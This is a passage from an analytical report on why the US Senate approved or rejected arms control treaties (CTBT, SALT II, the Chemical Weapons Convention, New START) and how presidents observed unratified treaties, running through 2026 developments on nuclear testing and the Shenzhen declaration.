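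Kimball, who wanted the treaty ratified, and Owens, who wanted it defeated, both faulted Clinton for making no serious effort to win votes until it was too late. Owens contrasted him with Woodrow Wilson, who toured the country in failing health to promote the Treaty of Versailles. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright did not announce a task force to work with senators on their objections and consider further conditions until November 1999, a month after the vote. Senate Democrats also erred by demanding a vote without finding out how many senators would oppose the treaty. The Los Angeles Times, in *Senate Rebuffs Clinton, Rejects Treaty to Ban Nuclear Testing*, said Lott had also misjudged by abruptly calling the vote to expose the Democrats' weakness.

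The Senate rejected the treaty despite broad public support. In a June 1999 poll cited by Kimball, 82 per cent of Americans, including 80 per cent of Republicans, wanted the Senate to approve it. But foreign policy rarely decides American elections, and Republican senators had more to fear from conservative activists than from a majority with only a mild interest in the subject.

Some of the difficulty began in the Geneva negotiations. American negotiators had at first sought an easy right to leave after ten years and an allowance for very small tests, both of which might have appealed to moderate Republicans. They dropped both when other governments, which wanted a complete and permanent ban, strongly opposed them. In Putnam's terms, the treaty acceptable abroad lay outside the American win-set. Helms said on the day of the vote that if the administration had asked for the Senate's advice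 before signing, it would have learned that a permanent ban on all tests would fail. Helms was not a neutral adviser, but foreign governments could have reached the same conclusion from the Republican majority elected in 1994, almost two years before Clinton signed.

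## Observing treaties the Senate never approved: SALT II and the test ban

The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999. Before that, it complied for years with two arms treaties with the Soviet Union that it had not ratified. A foreign government might conclude that it can rely to some extent on an American signature even without Senate approval. How far it can do so depends on why successive presidents complied, and they all had reasons besides the signature.

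### SALT II

Jimmy Carter and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty (SALT II) in Vienna on 18 June 1979. It limited each country to 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers, a limit that would fall to 2,250 by the end of 1981. It set lower limits on missiles with several warheads and on bombers with cruise missiles.

Carter sent SALT II to the Senate within days of signing it, but a dispute over a Soviet brigade in Cuba delayed the debate and cost the treaty support. The Foreign Relations Committee backed it in November by only 9 votes to 6. In December ten members of the Armed Services Committee endorsed a report's finding that the treaty in its existing form was contrary to American interests, and seven abstained. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan the following week. On 3 January 1980 Carter asked Robert Byrd, the majority leader,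 to postpone the debate so that the government could assess Soviet intentions. He said he still wanted the treaty ratified. The invasion also allowed him to avoid a vote he might well have lost.

Carter then announced that the United States would keep to the SALT II limits as long as the Soviet Union did, and Brezhnev gave a matching assurance. The interim duty under Article 18 also still applied, since neither government had renounced the treaty.

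Ronald Reagan called SALT II "fatally flawed" during his election campaign, and after he took office his administration made clear that it would not seek ratification. The administration later said that this ended the interim legal duty in 1981 and left only a political commitment. Reagan nevertheless said in May 1982 that he would do nothing to undercut the existing agreements if the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. He had a military reason, since the Soviet Union had active missile production lines and could have expanded its forces faster, while the United States had little ready to deploy that would have exceeded the limits.

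Reagan first had to decide whether to exceed the SALT II limits in 1985, when a new submarine was about to take the United States above 1,200 missiles with multiple warheads. He ordered the navy to dismantle an older submarine to stay within the total. By then he was accusing the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty's terms by testing a second new type of long-range missile, when only one was allowed, and by encrypting test signals that American monitors needed. The Soviet government replied that the missile was a permitted update of an old design. Reagan said he would continue to observe the limits if the Soviet Union corrected its behaviour and negotiated seriously on arms reductions.

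In May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would base its forces on the Soviet threat rather than the SALT limits. He cited Soviet violations and the lack of progress in the arms talks at Geneva. The House of Representatives voted that August to deny money for weapons above the limits, but dropped the measure in October during negotiations with the Senate. In late November the air force put into service one more bomber with cruise missiles than the treaty allowed.

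By then the United States had observed the SALT II limits for more than seven years. The treaty would have expired at the end of 1985, so American restraint outlasted the legal obligation that ratification would have created. The Soviet Union got almost everything from the United States that a ratified treaty would have given it.

The United States did less well. The Soviet Union declared 2,504 launchers and bombers when SALT II was signed, and the treaty would have required it to scrap about 250 of them. It never did, because the treaty never entered into force. Each side's promise not to undercut the treaty discouraged large increases but did not require either side to destroy weapons.

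### The Threshold Test Ban Treaty

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. Its 150-kiloton limit on underground tests was to apply from 31 March 1976. Gerald Ford sent it to the Senate in July 1976 together with a companion treaty on nuclear explosions for civil engineering. The Senate did not vote on either, but both governments had already said they would observe the limit in the meantime.

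In the 1980s the main obstacle was verification. Arms Control Wonk's article collection *The return of nuclear testing?* describes the treaty as stuck in the Senate under Reagan amid arguments over Soviet cheating. American analysts estimated the size of Soviet tests from shock waves recorded far away. The rock beneath the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, carried those waves more efficiently than the rock in Nevada, so a formula based on Nevada tests overestimated the size of Soviet explosions. The Reagan administration reported that several Soviet tests had probably exceeded 150 kilotons, but many seismologists disagreed.

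Reagan would not ratify the treaty without better measurements, and in 1988 the two governments arranged a trial in which scientists from each country measured one nuclear explosion at the other's test site. They estimated its size from how fast the shock wave crushed a cable buried near the bomb. In June 1990 George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a protocol that allowed such measurements for any test planned above 50 kilotons, and inspections for those above 35. The Senate approved the treaty 98 to 0 that September, and it entered into force in December, sixteen years after Nixon signed it.

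Supporters of the CTBT can take some encouragement from this. Both countries kept to the limit, or close enough that experts could not agree on a violation, and senators who had distrusted the treaty approved it unanimously once a new protocol made it easier to verify. But only two governments had to agree to that protocol, and both wanted it at the same time. The CTBT has 188 signatories, and many of them would oppose the changes most likely to win over American senators, as they did in Geneva.

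### The moratorium after the Senate vote

On the evening of 13 October 1999 Clinton said that the United States would continue to refrain from testing, and asked other governments to do the same. Albright wrote to foreign governments that the United States would continue to meet its obligations as a signatory and would seek another vote when conditions improved. Lott objected that the Senate had released the country from those obligations. Other governments had little reason to accept Lott's view while the president still said he wanted to ratify.

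The treaty went back to the Foreign Relations Committee and remains there, so a president could seek another vote without submitting it again.

American law does not prohibit nuclear testing either. In a 1992 spending act, Congress halted tests for nine months, allowed a small number until September 1996 and prohibited them after that unless another country tested. India and Pakistan tested in May 1998, which lifted the prohibition. Since then the moratorium has been a matter of presidential policy, although Congress could stop a test by refusing to fund it.

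It is also hard to credit the CTBT with the American moratorium, because the last American test took place in September 1992, four years before Clinton signed the treaty. The United States had less to gain from further tests than other countries did. Daryl Kimball's *The CTBT at 30* (Arms Control Association, 2026) puts the world total at more than 2,000 nuclear explosions, over half of them American. Stopping while it had more test data than any other country suited the United States, provided that its laboratories could maintain the existing weapons, and they have repeatedly reported that they can.

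### Four presidents without a vote

George W. Bush opposed the test ban treaty and never asked the Senate to reconsider it. In 2001 his officials explored whether he could withdraw it from the Senate, but State Department lawyers advised that he could not do so on his own. He kept the testing moratorium and left Clinton's signature on the treaty in place, though he renounced Clinton's signature on the International Criminal Court's statute.

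The Bush administration treated the test ban treaty's monitoring system separately from the treaty. In August 2001 it stopped paying for preparations for on-site inspections but kept funding the monitoring stations, whose data the United States could use. Other governments could count on American money for the part of the system that served American intelligence.

Barack Obama promised in Prague in April 2009 to pursue ratification of the CTBT "immediately and aggressively", but he never asked the Senate for a vote. At their strongest, Senate Democrats and their allies held 60 seats, so he needed at least seven Republicans. He won over thirteen for New START in December 2010, after months of work and a costly promise to modernise the nuclear arsenal. By January 2011 Republicans held 47 seats. His officials talked of rebuilding support for the CTBT before setting a date for a vote, to avoid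 repeating the defeat of 1999.

That caution was reasonable, but it meant nobody tested the Senate's opposition during Obama's presidency. He put New START first, which had the better chance of approval, and this used up much of the goodwill he would have needed for the CTBT. He does not appear to have offered senators conditions for the CTBT on anything like the same scale.

In his last months in office, Obama tried to strengthen the existing restraint on nuclear testing. In September 2016 the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France jointly stated that any nuclear explosion would defeat the object and purpose of the CTBT. The statement used the wording of Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The UN Security Council took note of it in a resolution. Republican senators accused Obama of trying to bind the country to a treaty they had rejected. Congress later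 restricted American contributions to the treaty's organisation, except for its monitoring system.

Donald Trump's administration announced in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, a formal statement of nuclear weapons policy, that the United States would not seek to ratify the test ban treaty but would continue to support its monitoring system. The government would not resume explosive testing unless necessary to keep the arsenal safe and effective, and it called on other nuclear powers to maintain their moratoriums. Joe Biden supported the treaty but did not seek a vote. By 2023 observers were blaming the split between the parties for the lack of 67 votes, according to Kommersant's *МИД РФ счел «туманными» перспективы вступления в силу запрета ядерных испытаний*.

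Presidents who did not want the test ban treaty have been in office for about half the time since the 1999 vote. The two-thirds rule was irrelevant in those years because nobody was asking the Senate to approve the treaty. The rule mattered under Obama and Biden, mainly by discouraging them from seeking approval.

### Trump's testing instruction

At the end of October 2025, Trump announced on social media that he had told the Department of War, his government's name for the Defense Department, to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, a podcast by two arms control specialists, pointed out that the Department of Energy is the one that tests nuclear weapons, and that it does so in many ways that involve no nuclear explosion. Some people thought Trump meant explosive tests, and others thought he meant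 test flights of missiles. Lewis and Stein found that later statements by the vice president and the defense secretary did not settle the question. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, said within days that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

Other officials were more open to explosive tests. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said in February 2026 that the United States would return to testing to match what he described as secret low-yield tests by China and Russia. *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests* (Tandon, 2026) reported that Yeaw ruled out huge atmospheric explosions and left the timing to Trump. The next month Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, told the Foreign Relations Committee that the government had not decided what any testing programme would look like. According to Newsmax's *State Dept*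 (2026), he said officials had not discussed atmospheric tests, but he did not rule out underground ones. Both men argued that not testing left the United States at an intolerable disadvantage, the phrase Paul Robinson had used before the 1999 vote.

Yeaw and DiNanno left open the options that treaties ratified by the United States allow. Those treaties prohibit atmospheric tests and large underground ones, but they would not bar a president from ordering a small underground test. The match may be partly coincidental, since atmospheric testing would also spread radioactive fallout and provoke public anger.

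On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, set off a large underground explosion in Nevada using chemical explosives. The agency said the purpose was to improve the detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA 2026). Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar* reports that engineers placed the explosive in a large cavity about 300 metres down to imitate a muffled test, and that the government had still not said clearly whether it would resume nuclear explosions.

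As of December 2026, the United States is not publicly known to have conducted an explosive nuclear test following Trump's instruction. On 9 October Kimball still described a resumption of testing as a threat. In mid-November Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation preparing for the CTBT's entry into force, discussed renewed testing as a future danger in an interview with Elena Chernenko (*«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»*). When Trump met the Chinese and Russian presidents in Shenzhen on 19 November, the three pledged to discuss nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

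### Russia and China

Russia ratified the CTBT on 30 June 2000, eight months after the Senate rejected it, and revoked that ratification in November 2023 to match the American position. Panamericana's *Rusia lanza advertencia sobre el reinicio de pruebas nucleares* reports that Russian officials promised at the time not to test as long as the United States did not. Russia remains a signatory and still runs its 32 monitoring facilities, the last of which it completed in December 2023.

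Russian foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova explained the ministry's position again on 24 September 2026, thirty years after the test ban treaty opened for signature. She blamed the treaty's poor prospects mainly on the United States, which had helped initiate it but then failed to ratify it. In remarks published in Interfax's *МИД отметил, что РФ продолжает соблюдать свой добровольный мораторий на ядерные испытания*, she rejected the American explanation that Congress would not pass it, saying that Congress legislates quickly when the political establishment badly wants something.

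Zakharova's comparison ignores the two-thirds rule. An urgent spending bill can pass both houses with votes mostly from one party, but the CTBT could not. Her complaint is more convincing as a criticism of presidents, because none has put the treaty to a vote in 27 years. Officials who cite the Senate's opposition therefore rely on an old result and their own estimates.

The United States had not ratified the treaty when Russia joined it in 2000, and still had not when Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Sputnik's *Amenaza directa a la moratoria* (2026), a report by a Russian state news agency, quotes Zakharova as saying that Russia had waited more than twenty years and that this could not last forever. That may be sincere, but it does not explain why Russia stopped waiting in the second year of its full-scale war in Ukraine, when it had other reasons to put pressure on the United States.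 Whatever Russia's real motive, the American failure to ratify gave it an argument that was hard for American diplomats to answer.

On 5 November 2025, Vladimir Putin responded to Trump's instruction by saying that Russia had no plans to abandon its obligations under the CTBT but would have to respond if the United States or another signatory carried out a full-scale test. According to Kommersant, Russian officials also received orders to prepare the Novaya Zemlya test site as a precaution. Mikhail Ulyanov, a Russian envoy in Vienna, repeated the warning in November 2026 and said it would be too optimistic to completely rule out a return to testing. The Russian moratorium thus openly depends on American conduct, much as American observance of SALT II depended on Soviet conduct.

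China signed the CTBT and announced a testing moratorium in 1996, but it has not ratified the treaty. In February 2026 American officials accused China of a secret low-yield test at its Lop Nur site on 22 June 2020, citing a small seismic event recorded in Kazakhstan. The Chinese government called the claim a lie. Tandon reported that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, found no unusual activity in satellite images of the site, and that Floyd's organisation had detected nothing that looked like a nuclear test but could not rule out one below 500 tons.

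### What conduct cannot supply

For most practical purposes, the signatories have had a test ban since the late 1990s. India and Pakistan tested in 1998 and North Korea between 2006 and 2017, but none had signed. Floyd told Chernenko that the treaty's monitoring network, now more than 90 per cent complete, can detect a 500-ton explosion anywhere in the world. Its designers originally aimed to detect explosions twice that size, and the Hiroshima bomb was about 30 times as large.

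The network will never be able to detect the smallest nuclear explosions. For those, the treaty allows governments to ask each other for explanations and, if doubts remain, inspectors to visit the site. In November 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, practised such an inspection in Namibia. Until the treaty enters into force, no real inspection can take place and, as Kommersant notes, governments have no legal duty to pass on data from their monitoring stations.

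The dispute over Lop Nur is the kind of case inspections were designed for. Had the treaty been in force, the United States could have requested an inspection in 2020, when any evidence would have been fresh. Instead it made the accusation nearly six years later, on evidence that outside specialists considered inconclusive, and used the accusation to justify a possible return to testing. When American officials call the treaty unverifiable, they are partly describing a result of its not being in force, for which the United States shares responsibility.

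Governments could arrange some access without the treaty, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1988. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the NNSA, said the United States was open to letting other nuclear powers use radiation detectors to observe its small underground experiments, if they allowed the same. Kimball wants the nuclear powers to agree on such visits now. The visits would depend on each government's continued consent, so a country with something to hide could decline.

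American ratification alone would not bring the treaty into force. Nine of the 44 named states have yet to ratify it, and three of these (India, Pakistan and North Korea) have not signed it. If the Senate had approved the treaty in 1999, the United States would most likely still be waiting for the others, but it would have been in a stronger position to press China to ratify, and Russia would have lost its stated reason for revoking its ratification.

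The Senate's refusal to approve the test ban therefore did not by itself leave later presidents free to test. Even if the United States had ratified the treaty, they would have been under little more than an interim duty, because it is still not in force. If the United States has only signed, a president can end that duty with a letter like the one Bush sent about the International Criminal Court. Trump had apparently sent no such letter by September 2026, when Kommersant still counted the United States among the signatories.

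If the test ban treaty entered into force, a president who wanted to test would have to give six months' notice and explain publicly which extraordinary events had made withdrawal necessary. This would make testing politically harder, but it might not delay a test. NNSA has estimated that even a simple underground test would take six to ten months to prepare, and a fully instrumented one two to three years.

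## Arms treaties the Senate approved, and what approval cost

In April 1997, two and a half years before it rejected the test ban, the Senate voted 74 to 26 to approve a treaty abolishing chemical weapons. In December 2010 it approved New START by 71 to 26. Clinton and Obama both needed Republican votes and made concessions to get them. Obama's concessions were mostly commitments of American money. Some of Clinton's left other countries with weaker inspection rights in the United States than the treaty had promised them.

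### How Clinton found 74 votes

Countries that join the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons, and to destroy any they own. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit weapons depots and ordinary chemical plants. George H. W. Bush's administration signed the convention in January 1993, a week before he left office, and Clinton sent it to the Senate that November.

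The Senate planned to vote on the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 1996, and the convention would probably have lost. Bob Dole, the Republican candidate for president, had raised objections to it. The Clinton administration asked for a postponement and the Senate agreed, which gave officials seven months to bargain. By April 1997 they had won Dole's support. Supporters of the nuclear test ban asked for a similar delay in 1999 but did not get it.

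The CWC also had a deadline, because enough countries had ratified it by October 1996 for it to take effect on 29 April 1997 with or without the United States. If the Senate had not acted, Americans would have had no part in running the inspectorate, and American chemical companies would eventually have faced trade restrictions. Senators faced no such pressure over the test ban, which cannot take effect without the United States. Giving up chemical weapons also required little sacrifice from the armed forces. In its resolution of ratification, the U.S. Senate (1997) cited a law that already required the destruction of the American stockpile by the end of 2004.

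Jesse Helms opposed the convention but agreed on 17 April to let it out of his committee. The next day Clinton announced that he would merge the government's separate arms control and information agencies into the State Department, which Helms had wanted for years. The timing suggests a bargain in which Helms allowed the full Senate to vote on the treaty, though he still voted against it.

Trent Lott's support came later and required a smaller concession. On the day of the vote, Clinton wrote to Lott that he would be prepared to withdraw from the Chemical Weapons Convention if other countries used its provisions on chemical trade and defensive equipment to spread weapons technology. Lott then announced that he would vote in favour.

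The two sides had meanwhile negotiated 28 conditions, which the Senate adopted together, as the Congressional Record shows. Helms wanted five more. One would have delayed American ratification until Russia ratified, and another would have required the president to renegotiate parts of the text. The Senate removed all five by simple majority, for which the 45 Democrats needed only a few Republican votes. All the Democrats and 29 of the 55 Republicans then voted for the Chemical Weapons Convention, five days before it took effect, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Ratifies CWC* (1997).

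### Twenty-eight conditions

Clinton described the resolution as having "unusual breadth and scope" (Clinton, *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention*, 1997). He promised to carry out its conditions but reserved his own constitutional powers.

Most of the Senate's conditions on the Chemical Weapons Convention created work for the American government and took nothing from other members. They required the president to maintain export controls on chemicals, strengthen the army's chemical defences, brief Congress four times a year on other countries' compliance and certify annually that the convention was not significantly harming American companies. If another member's violation lasted more than a year, the president had to ask the Senate for a resolution supporting continued membership. The conditions do not specify what would happen if the Senate refused.

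A few of the Senate's conditions on the Chemical Weapons Convention affected the other members. The convention forbids reservations to its articles, but Condition 1 required the president to inform every member that the Senate claimed the right to attach them anyway. The day after the vote, Clinton certified in his *Message to the Congress on the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) that he had done so. Condition 22 capped the annual American contribution to the OPCW at $25 million, adjusted for inflation, with an allowance for extra verification costs during the first ten years.

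Condition 28 dealt with owners who refused to let inspectors in. For a routine visit, the government would need an administrative warrant from a judge. For a challenge inspection, which one member requests because it suspects another of cheating, the government would need a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. The warrant requirement could delay an inspection, or prevent it if the evidence was thin. But the convention lets governments take account of their constitutional rules on searches, so the condition had some basis in the treaty's text.

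Condition 18 is harder to reconcile with the convention. It required the president to certify that no sample collected in the United States would go to a foreign laboratory, while the convention provides for independent analysis at OPCW-approved laboratories. Some of those are American, so inspectors could still have samples tested, but they would have to rely on American laboratories to help decide whether the United States was cheating.

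### The power to refuse an inspection

After the Senate approved the convention, Congress still had to pass an ordinary law to give inspectors access to private companies. Both houses passed that law in October 1998, a year and a half after the Senate vote. American chemical plants did not open to OPCW inspectors until 2000.

The law went further than the Senate's conditions. Under the US Code, the president may deny a request to inspect any American facility if the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests" of the US. The convention contains no such exception. A member cannot refuse a challenge inspection, and only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's executive council can stop one. The president can also reject individual inspectors as a risk to national security or the economy, and no court can review that decision. According to the US Code's *Procedures for inspections*,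 inspectors may not examine research, pricing, patent or personnel data unless the convention requires it.

According to the Congressional Research Service (2002), the Senate Judiciary Committee added both the power to refuse inspections and the statutory ban on sending samples abroad when it revised the bill. Defenders of these provisions wanted to protect military secrets and companies' confidential information. The convention's supporters replied that blocking a challenge inspection would violate one of the convention's basic premises, and that other countries might copy the provision. They had hoped to remove it when the House and Senate reconciled their versions of the bill, but the two chambers never did so because Congress put the bill unamended into a large spending act.

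*Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, in Issues in Science and Technology, accused Congress of foolishly undercutting its own achievement by weakening verification. The criticism is persuasive about the power to refuse inspections, because the convention already let governments cover sensitive equipment and limit which rooms inspectors entered. Governments could therefore protect most secrets without turning inspectors away. Defenders of the power still had a real concern about secrecy, and any inspection of AI companies would raise it again.

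The practical damage is hard to measure because no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so no president had one to refuse. Governments may have held back for many reasons, including fear of retaliation and reluctance to reveal intelligence. But the American exception made it harder for the United States to insist on access elsewhere.

The United States met its central obligation under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but late. With inspectors watching, it destroyed the last of its declared chemical weapons in July 2023, sixteen years after the original deadline of April 2007. Five presidents from both parties continued the work.

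### New START and the price of modernisation

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and allowed each country to inspect the other's bases. When the Senate voted in December 2010, Democrats and their allies held 58 seats, so Obama needed nine Republican votes if every senator voted.

To win Senate approval of New START, Obama concentrated on Jon Kyl, who had recruited opponents of the test ban treaty in 1999. Most Republicans were content to let Kyl negotiate for them. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) counts at least thirty exchanges between Kyl and the administration from August 2009 to November 2010. Kyl wanted more spending on the nuclear weapons the treaty would leave in place and on the factories and laboratories that maintained them. When Obama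 submitted the treaty in May 2010, he promised $80 billion for this over ten years, which he acknowledged was more than he would have preferred. In November he added $4.1 billion, bringing the total to about $85 billion.

Kyl turned against the treaty that month anyway. Obama kept the offer open and found another conservative sponsor in Bob Corker of Tennessee. Secretaries of state who had served the previous five Republican presidents published a joint article supporting the treaty, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff endorsed it.

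Many Republicans feared that New START would restrict missile defence. Its preamble acknowledged a relationship between offensive and defensive weapons, and Russia had said it might withdraw if American defences grew too strong. The treaty's only binding restriction on missile defence was a ban on converting long-range missile launchers to hold interceptors, which the Pentagon did not plan to do. On 18 December Obama assured senators in a letter that the treaty would not limit American missile defences and that work on a system in Europe was going ahead. The Senate rejected an amendment to delete the preamble passage, a change that would have forced Obama to reopen talks with Moscow.

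The Senate approved the treaty on 22 December with 13 Republicans in favour. Three senators did not vote, so it needed 65 votes, and it received 71. Kreps and colleagues quote the New York Times as noting that no earlier arms control treaty with Moscow had been ratified after as much opposition in its final vote.

The timing of the vote probably mattered more than the margin suggests. Republicans had gained seats in the November elections, but the new senators would not take office until January. Three of the 13 Republican supporters, Robert Bennett, Judd Gregg and George Voinovich, were about to leave the Senate. In the new Senate, the other ten and the 53 members of the Democratic caucus would have supplied 63 votes, four short of the 67 needed if all 100 senators voted.

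Corker and his colleagues were also relying on a promise that depended on Congress. Under pressure to cut spending, Congress provided less modernisation money for 2012 than Obama had planned. When Obama's next budget request also fell below the plan, Republicans accused him of breaking the bargain. The modernisation programme still continued under his successors and grew much more expensive.

### The ratification premium

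Republican presidents have usually had an easier time with arms treaties. Kreps and colleagues explain this with a mathematical model, a detailed comparison of four agreements, and a list of 15 major agreements involving Moscow since 1945.

The model concerns a president, a senator whose vote decides the outcome and a specialist senator whom colleagues trust. Each of them cares about military strength and about having resources left for other purposes. If *m* is the share of American resources spent on the military and *f* is the rival country's share, each person's benefit is:

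(1 − *m*) + *g* × *m* / (*m* + *f*)

The fraction is the American share of whatever the two countries are competing for. A higher *g* means a person values that competition more, so hawks have a high *g* and doves a low one.

The president and the specialist know whether the rival will keep its side of a treaty, but the deciding senator does not. A hawkish president would sign only if the rival was likely to comply, so the senator can take reassurance from the signature. A strongly dovish president would want to cut American forces even if the rival cheated, so the senator learns little from the signature and may reject a safe treaty.

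An endorsement from a hawkish specialist can solve this problem, even if everyone knows the president won it with concessions. The specialist would demand larger concessions to endorse an unsafe treaty, so the deciding senator can judge the treaty's safety partly by how much the president conceded. The usual concession is military spending that the treaty does not restrict. Kreps and colleagues call this extra cost the "ratification premium".

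Nixon won approval of the SALT I agreements in 1972 after promising a new submarine and a new bomber, but his government had wanted both anyway. Carter faced harder terms for SALT II in 1979. Senator Sam Nunn, a Democrat respected on defence, demanded that military spending grow by 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, while Carter had proposed 3 per cent. Carter announced about 4 per cent on 12 December, two weeks before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended the treaty's chances of approval.

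George W. Bush's Moscow Treaty of 2002 called for each side to cut its deployed warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 but had no inspection system of its own. The Democrat John Kerry called it flimsy, yet the Senate approved it 95 to 0 without costly concessions. Obama's New START treaty set a similar limit and added inspections, but to win approval he had to promise $85 billion for the nuclear weapons complex.

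The votes show a similar pattern, with the percentages counting only senators who voted.

| Treaty and year signed | President who signed | Senate vote | Republicans in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Kennedy, Democrat | 80–19 | 76% |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Nixon, Republican | 88–2 | 98% |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | Reagan, Republican | 93–5 | 91% |
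| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | Clinton, Democrat | 48–51 | 7% |
| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | Bush, Republican | 95–0 | 100% |
| New START, 2010 | Obama, Democrat | 71–26 | 33% |

Reagan's INF Treaty eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Conservatives had trusted him on the Soviet Union for decades, which fits the theory. But the treaty also required the Soviet Union to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States, and relations with Mikhail Gorbachev were improving. Either factor might have won a large majority for a Democratic president too. Kreps and colleagues include the INF vote in their list but do not examine how Reagan won it.

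The Senate eventually approved all nine of the listed agreements that Republican presidents signed and four of the six that Democrats signed, but the researchers found no significant difference between the rates. With so few cases, chance could easily explain the gap. If the president's party made no difference, both failures would still fall among the Democratic agreements one time in seven. There is better support for the finding that Democratic presidents have had to make larger concessions, although it rests mainly on two pairs of cases that also differ in other ways. For example, Russia's invasion of Georgia in 2008 had made senators more suspicious by the time Obama sought their votes.

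Party loyalty could account for much of the pattern. Three-quarters of Republicans supported Kennedy's treaty in 1963, and a third supported Obama's. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that, in their model, senators who oppose a treaty out of hawkish conviction behave the same as those who want to deny the president a victory. Either way, they expect growing division between the parties to increase the concessions needed for approval and to push Democratic presidents towards agreements that avoid the Senate.

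The Chemical Weapons Convention is not on their list, but it fits the argument well. A Republican president had signed it, yet Clinton still had to make concessions to Republicans to win the Senate votes.

Foreign governments should pay attention to the form those concessions take. Russia does not seem to have objected to Obama's spending promises, although they strengthened the forces New START left unrestricted. With the CWC, however, Congress reduced the inspection access that other members had already negotiated and had granted in return.

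### What happened to New START

New START took effect in February 2011, and both countries had met its limits by the February 2018 deadline. Trump called it a bad deal in his first term but did not withdraw. The treaty had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years if both governments agreed. Biden and Putin extended it for the full five in February 2021, two days before it would have expired. The extension needed no new Senate vote because the Senate had approved the extension clause in 2010.

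Russia was the first to stop carrying out New START. Inspections had paused during the Covid-19 pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume. Putin suspended Russian participation in February 2023, a year into the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but promised to stay within the treaty's numerical limits. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and later withheld its own data in response. The verification system collapsed more than twelve years after the ratification fight, which was the most contested part of the treaty's history in Washington, and the Senate had nothing to do with the collapse.

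Putin proposed in September 2025 that the United States and Russia keep to New START's central limits for another year after the treaty expired. Trump turned this down, and the treaty lapsed in February 2026 without any attempt to negotiate a successor, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Marco Rubio called instead for a new era of arms control that included China.

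Trump did not break New START by refusing Putin's proposal, because the treaty had no provision for a second extension and Putin was proposing a voluntary arrangement without inspections. The Senate's approval in 2010 had given Russia an American commitment for up to fifteen years, and the United States stayed in the treaty for all fifteen. That approval did not oblige the president in 2026 to seek a replacement. Both countries have a general duty under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to pursue negotiations on ending the arms race, but that duty sets no deadline and no limit on weapons.

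### The declaration of November 2026

Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The full text, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points, and only the last concerns nuclear weapons. In that point, the leaders reaffirm that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise three-way talks on lowering nuclear risks and stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

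The declaration is only a political commitment. The promise of talks is the only new undertaking on nuclear weapons, and it includes no date, format or agenda. The leaders did not agree to limit or reduce their arsenals, restore the New START limits, admit inspectors or refrain from nuclear tests.

Reagan and Gorbachev first used the sentence about nuclear war in 1985, and the three countries repeated it with Britain and France in January 2022, weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The Arms Control Association points out that the 2022 statement included the goal of a world without nuclear weapons, which the Shenzhen text omits. The five countries have held regular nuclear talks since 2010, without tangible results on disarmament.

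Xi gave one possible sign that China's position was shifting. In remarks published before the meeting, he did not repeat his government's usual position that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before China joins arms control talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). An omission from one statement is weak evidence of a new policy. China also ended its last formal nuclear talks with the United States after a single meeting in November 2023, citing American arms sales to Taiwan.

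*From declaration to feasibility*, an analysis from the European research institute ECFR, calls the nuclear language modest and non-committal but identifies some practical steps that could follow. The United States, Russia and China could warn one another before missile launches, as Russia already does with each of the other two under separate agreements. China could set up a round-the-clock crisis centre like those in Washington and Moscow. More ambitiously, each country could voluntarily limit itself to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, the old New START limit. China is unlikely to exceed that number even if it loads every launcher it has.

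Trump could accept a voluntary limit without asking the Senate, but ECFR warns that such a limit could become unstable without formal verification. Binding limits would be harder to approve at home. The law lets Congress authorise them by statute, but the Senate declared in Condition 25 of its CWC resolution that it would consider militarily significant limits only as treaties.

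## Climate agreements: Kyoto, Paris and the 1992 convention

American presidents have handled climate agreements in three different ways. George H. W. Bush ratified the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in 1992 with the Senate's approval. Bill Clinton's government signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998, but he never sent it to the Senate. Barack Obama joined the Paris Agreement in 2016 without asking the Senate. As of December 2026, the United States is outside both Kyoto and Paris and has given notice that it will leave the convention.

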